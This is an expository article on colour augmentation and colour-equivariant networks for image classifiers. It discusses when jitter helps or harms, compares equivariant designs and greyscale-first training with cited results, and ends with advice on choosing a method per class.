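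A robot experiment shows more clearly how jitter can suppress useful colour. In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) trained models to control a robot arm using camera images and written instructions. In one task, the instruction specified either a red ball or a blue ball, both the same shape. A model trained without jitter succeeded in 78.8 per cent of trials. Training with hue shifts of up to 180 degrees reduced this to at most 48.8 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected if the robot chose a ball at random and always handled it correctly.

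The jittered models still succeeded in up to 90.5 per cent of trials with greyscale input, so they had not lost the ability to handle objects. When the researchers varied saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but not hue, success on the red and blue balls rose to 95.0 per cent. The hue changes therefore caused the harm, not augmentation in general.

### Gains and losses by class

A classifier's average accuracy can rise while its accuracy on some classes falls sharply. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun, 2022) found that training on random crops raised a ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet but lowered its accuracy on barn spiders from 68 to 46 per cent. One reason it gives is that the same alteration can leave the label correct for one class but not for another. For example, colour jitter has little effect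 on zebras but affects classes with a typical colour, such as basketballs.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 with mild colour jitter on half of the images. Average accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 0.1 points, and stronger jitter lowered it. Accuracy rose for most classes but fell for a significant number. The pairs of classes that the network confused more often with jitter tended to differ in colour or texture. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each class has only 50 validation images, so a single image changes a class's accuracy by two points.

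Their explanation is that augmentation makes classes overlap. If jitter turns some training lemons green but keeps the label "lemon", the network may start to call limes lemons. The altered lemons then reduce accuracy for limes.

This suggests reducing jitter for lemons to protect limes. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the idea with random crops, weakening augmentation for the 50 classes that the network increasingly predicted by mistake. Accuracy on the 50 classes that augmentation had harmed most rose from 53.9 to 56.3 per cent, while overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. An earlier method, which switched off augmentation for the harmed classes themselves, had lowered their accuracy to 43.0 per cent.

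Some of the reported harm comes from ImageNet's labels. With random crops, the 50 most affected classes lost about 5 points when scored against the original labels, but only 1 point when the researchers accepted any of several correct labels for an image. A later study, *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024), reports a training method that, with colour jitter, made accuracy more even across classes than competing methods did.

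Overlap may also explain why jitter did poorly in *Self-Supervised Learning of Color Constancy* (Ernst, López and colleagues, 2024). Colour constancy is the ability to see an object's colour as roughly the same under different lights. The researchers rendered 50 cubes that differed only in hue, lit by changing coloured spotlights, and trained a small network to represent successive views of a cube similarly. A simple classifier identified the cubes better from this network's features than from those of a network trained with jitter.

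Neighbouring cubes differed in hue by about 7 degrees, while the jitter shifted hue by up to 72 degrees, so altered images of different cubes often looked the same. The jittered network was also trained only on evenly lit cubes, without shadows or mixed lighting. Jitter is therefore a poor substitute for realistic lighting changes when small differences in colour matter.

### Sharing filters across hues

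A colour-equivariant network is an alternative to altering the training images. Its internal features shift in a predictable way when the hues of the input shift, so it can apply what it learns about a shape in one colour to the same shape in another. The version by Lengyel and colleagues works as follows:

1. Take a filter in the first layer and make three copies, with the hue of its weights rotated by 0, 120 and 240 degrees.
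2. Apply all three copies at every position in the image, which gives one response per hue.
3. In later layers, combine the three responses using filters whose weights rotate in the same order, so that the responses continue to shift together.
4. Before the final classification, either keep the three responses separate or pool them by taking the largest.

Rotating the hue by any of these three angles only reorders the weights for red, green and blue, as a channel swap does. The table shows a one-pixel filter. Each response is the sum of the pixel's channel values, each multiplied by its weight.

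| Copy of the filter | Weights for red, green, blue | Red berry (0.9, 0.2, 0.1) | Green berry (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.45 |
| Green | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | −0.30 | 0.75 |
| Blue | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | −0.45 | −0.30 |

Both berries produce the same three responses, but in a different order. A network that keeps the responses separate can identify the first berry as red and the second as green, but pooling them gives 0.75 for both berries and removes this information. The copies come from one set of learned weights, so training on red berries also improves the detection of green ones.

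Lengyel and colleagues used coloured digits to compare networks that keep their responses to different colours separate with networks that pool them. In one test, the network had to name both the digit and its colour, which gave 30 classes, some with very few training images. The network that kept the responses separate scored 91.4 per cent, against 71.6 per cent for an ordinary network, and most of the gain came from the rare combinations of digit and colour. The pooled network scored 29.4 per cent, close to the maximum of 33 per cent for a network that recognises every digit but guesses among three colours.

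In a second test, the network had to name only the digit. Each digit had its own typical hue, 36 degrees from the next, and the researchers varied how far individual examples differed from it. The network that kept colour did better when the hues were consistent, but pooling did better once their standard deviation reached 48 degrees. The hues of neighbouring digits then overlapped heavily, so colour still carried some information, but apparently too little to justify the network capacity it used.

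For photographs, the researchers pooled the responses before the final layer. They also built hybrid networks that shared filters across hues only in the first two of four stages. All the networks had about the same number of parameters. The table gives accuracy on the original images and average accuracy across hue shifts.

| Network | Flowers: original | Flowers: shifted | Cars: original | Cars: shifted | ImageNet: original | ImageNet: shifted |
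|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8% | 13.4% | 76.5% | 55.6% | 69.7% | 54.7% |
| Equivariant, all stages | 68.2% | 33.3% | 76.2% | 67.2% | 66.9% | 56.9% |
| Equivariant, two stages | 68.4% | 33.3% | 77.1% | 68.2% | 70.0% | 62.3% |
| Ordinary, jitter | 68.8% | 68.4% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 69.4% | 67.1% |
| Equivariant, all stages, jitter | 74.2% | 73.9% | 79.8% | 79.8% | 65.6% | 64.5% |
| Equivariant, two stages, jitter | 71.7% | 71.4% | 80.3% | 80.3% | 69.4% | 68.7% |

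Without jitter, sharing filters more than doubled accuracy on hue-shifted flowers, but jitter alone gave much higher accuracy. The equivariant flower network was accurate at hue shifts of −120, 0 and 120 degrees, but its accuracy fell quickly between those angles. Jitter improves accuracy at the angles in between, which is probably why combining it with shared filters worked best on flowers.

The robustness to hue shifts comes from pooling. When the researchers removed pooling, the network behaved like an ordinary one on hue-shifted images. Keeping colour and sharing filters can therefore help a network learn rare colours without making it robust to hue shifts.

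The pooled network keeps some colour information. It gives the same answer when every hue in a picture rotates by 120 degrees, but it can still detect small differences in hue and contrasts between colours. This may help explain how the equivariant flower network with jitter scored 74.2 per cent on the original images, more than the ordinary network in either form.

Sharing filters in every stage lowered accuracy on the original ImageNet photographs by 2.9 points. To keep the number of parameters constant, the researchers had to give the network fewer channels, which reduces what else it can learn. This network also needed almost three times as many calculations per image as the ordinary network. The two-stage version needed about twice as many and avoided the loss in accuracy.

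### Extending the method to saturation and luminance

Hue lies on a circle, so rotating a hue always gives another valid hue, but saturation and luminance each have a minimum and a maximum. An earlier equivariant design, from 2024, treated saturation and luminance as positions on an endless line and clipped any value that went out of range. If saturation runs from 0 to 1, adding 0.5 to a value of 0.8 gives 1.3, which is clipped to 1. Subtracting 0.5 then gives 0.5 instead of the original 0.8. Inside the network, the design also used zeros in place of missing shifted copies, which caused further errors.

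Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, remove the ends by placing the values on a circle. For a saturation s between 0 and 1, they find an angle θ for which

s = 0.5 + 0.5 sin θ

They then rotate θ in equal steps and convert each new angle back to a saturation. For example, a saturation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, and successive quarter-turns from there give 0.9, 0.2, 0.1 and then 0.8 again. Every value stays within the valid range, and turning the angle back restores the original. Each saturation strictly between 0 and 1 corresponds to two angles, so mathematicians call this construction a double cover.

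The researchers measured how far a network's features differed from the predicted ones after a saturation shift. The average error, where 0 is a perfect match, was 0.445 for the earlier design. For the new one it was 0.00000466, which is small enough to be rounding error.

This exactness applies to rotations of the angle, which do not correspond to ordinary fading. For example, a quarter-turn raises a saturation of 0.5 to 1 but one of 0.8 only to 0.9. Tests with more realistic changes are therefore needed to show whether the method helps in practice.

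One such test used Camelyon17, a collection of lymph-node slides from five hospitals. Yang and colleagues trained networks on slides from three of the hospitals and tested them on slides from another. An ordinary ResNet-50 was right 71.1 per cent of the time, and sharing filters across hues alone raised this to 72.5 per cent. The best versions of the earlier and new designs, both equivariant only to saturation, scored 83.9 and 87.9 per cent respectively.

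Saturation varied between the hospitals, which fits this pattern. The score of 87.9 per cent is probably somewhat optimistic for a new hospital, since it is the best of six versions tested on the same slides. Scores also varied between training runs, with a spread of 2 to 3 points for the best version of each design and almost 8 points for the ordinary network.

Results on everyday photographs were mixed. The table compares an ordinary network with the saturation-equivariant one on original images and on images with saturation reduced by 0.5.

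| Collection | Ordinary: original | Ordinary: faded | Equivariant: original | Equivariant: faded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 81.4% | 69.7% | 78.5% | 79.0% |
| Caltech-101 | 67.3% | 43.7% | 63.3% | 57.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.0% | 52.4% | 64.9% | 58.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 74.6% | 62.7% | 76.5% | 57.1% |

In three of the collections, the equivariant network lost about 3 or 4 points on the original images and gained between 6 and 14 on the faded ones. On faded images of cars, it did worse than the ordinary network. An ordinary network trained with AugMix, a general augmentation method, scored 64.5 per cent on faded Caltech-101 images, more than any equivariant version.

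The exact method's advantage for luminance depended on the images. In one test, networks trained on grey images of objects in medium light had to classify objects in dim light. The exact method scored 85.6 per cent, the earlier one 65.2 and an ordinary network 62.3. On everyday photographs that the researchers had darkened, the exact method had no consistent advantage over the earlier one. On CIFAR-10, for example, the exact method scored 74.7 per cent, the earlier one 74.4 and an ordinary network 63.2. A network exactly equivariant to hue, saturation and luminance together used about 32 times as much memory in training as an ordinary network, and each training step was about 12 times slower.

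### Training on greyscale first

A simpler method changes the order of the training images. It comes from research on children born with dense cataracts in both eyes whose sight was restored years later. In *Impact of early visual experience on later usage of color cues* (2024), Marin Vogelsang, Lukas Vogelsang, Priti Gupta and colleagues found that these children were much worse at recognising objects in black and white than in colour, while normally sighted children did equally well with both.

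Newborns have poor colour vision, so the researchers proposed that infants first learn to recognise objects by luminance and add colour later. Children who gain their sight late see rich colour from the start and may rely on it too much.

MIT News' *Study explains why the brain can robustly recognize images, even without color* describes an experiment in which researchers trained AlexNet on greyscale and colour images in different orders. A network trained first on greyscale and then on colour recognised both kinds of image well and coped with other colour changes, while one trained only on colour did poorly on greyscale and recoloured images.

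Reversing the order worked less well, although two accounts describe the failure differently. MIT News reports that the colour-first network was worse than the greyscale-first network at recognising greyscale images. Yale Scientific's *Hue’s the Thing…* reports that it became very good at greyscale but no longer recognised colour images well. In both accounts, the order affected the results, so the benefit did not come only from seeing both kinds of image.

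The greyscale-first network learned filters that responded more to luminance, and these changed little when colour images were introduced. This fits Scimeca and colleagues' finding that networks rely more on colour than on other equally good cues. Training on greyscale images first removes this easy cue while the network forms its first features. But the benefit may not last if the later colour images contain a strong shortcut, as happened with Park and colleagues' textures.

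Comparing the two orders does not show whether training on greyscale first is better than random greyscale conversion, which mixes both kinds of image throughout training. The experiments with children also cannot isolate the effect of early colour, because children who gain their sight late miss many other kinds of visual experience.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on whether colour varies more within classes or between them in the images the classifier will receive. Invariance is better when colour varies widely within classes and hardly separates them. This is true of car models, where jitter improved accuracy even on images in their original colours. It is also true of faces, where greyscale training hardly reduced accuracy in Bhatta and colleagues' experiments.

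If colour separates the classes but some colours are rare in training, a better choice is a network that shares filters across hues but keeps a separate response for each hue. The evidence for this comes mainly from the coloured digits.

If each class has a consistent colour that helps to identify it, and that colour will be as reliable in deployment as in training, then training should let the network use it. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, training with colour jitter and channel swaps lowered accuracy by almost 6 points on birds in their natural colours.

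When only one property of colour is unreliable, it makes sense to restrict only that property. The robot could still tell red from blue after training that varied saturation and brightness but not hue, and the tissue classifier gained most from equivariance to saturation alone.

Many collections include some classes that colour helps to identify, such as lemons and limes, and others that it does not, such as cars. A developer should therefore compare accuracy for each class, on both original and altered images, before applying one method to the whole collection.
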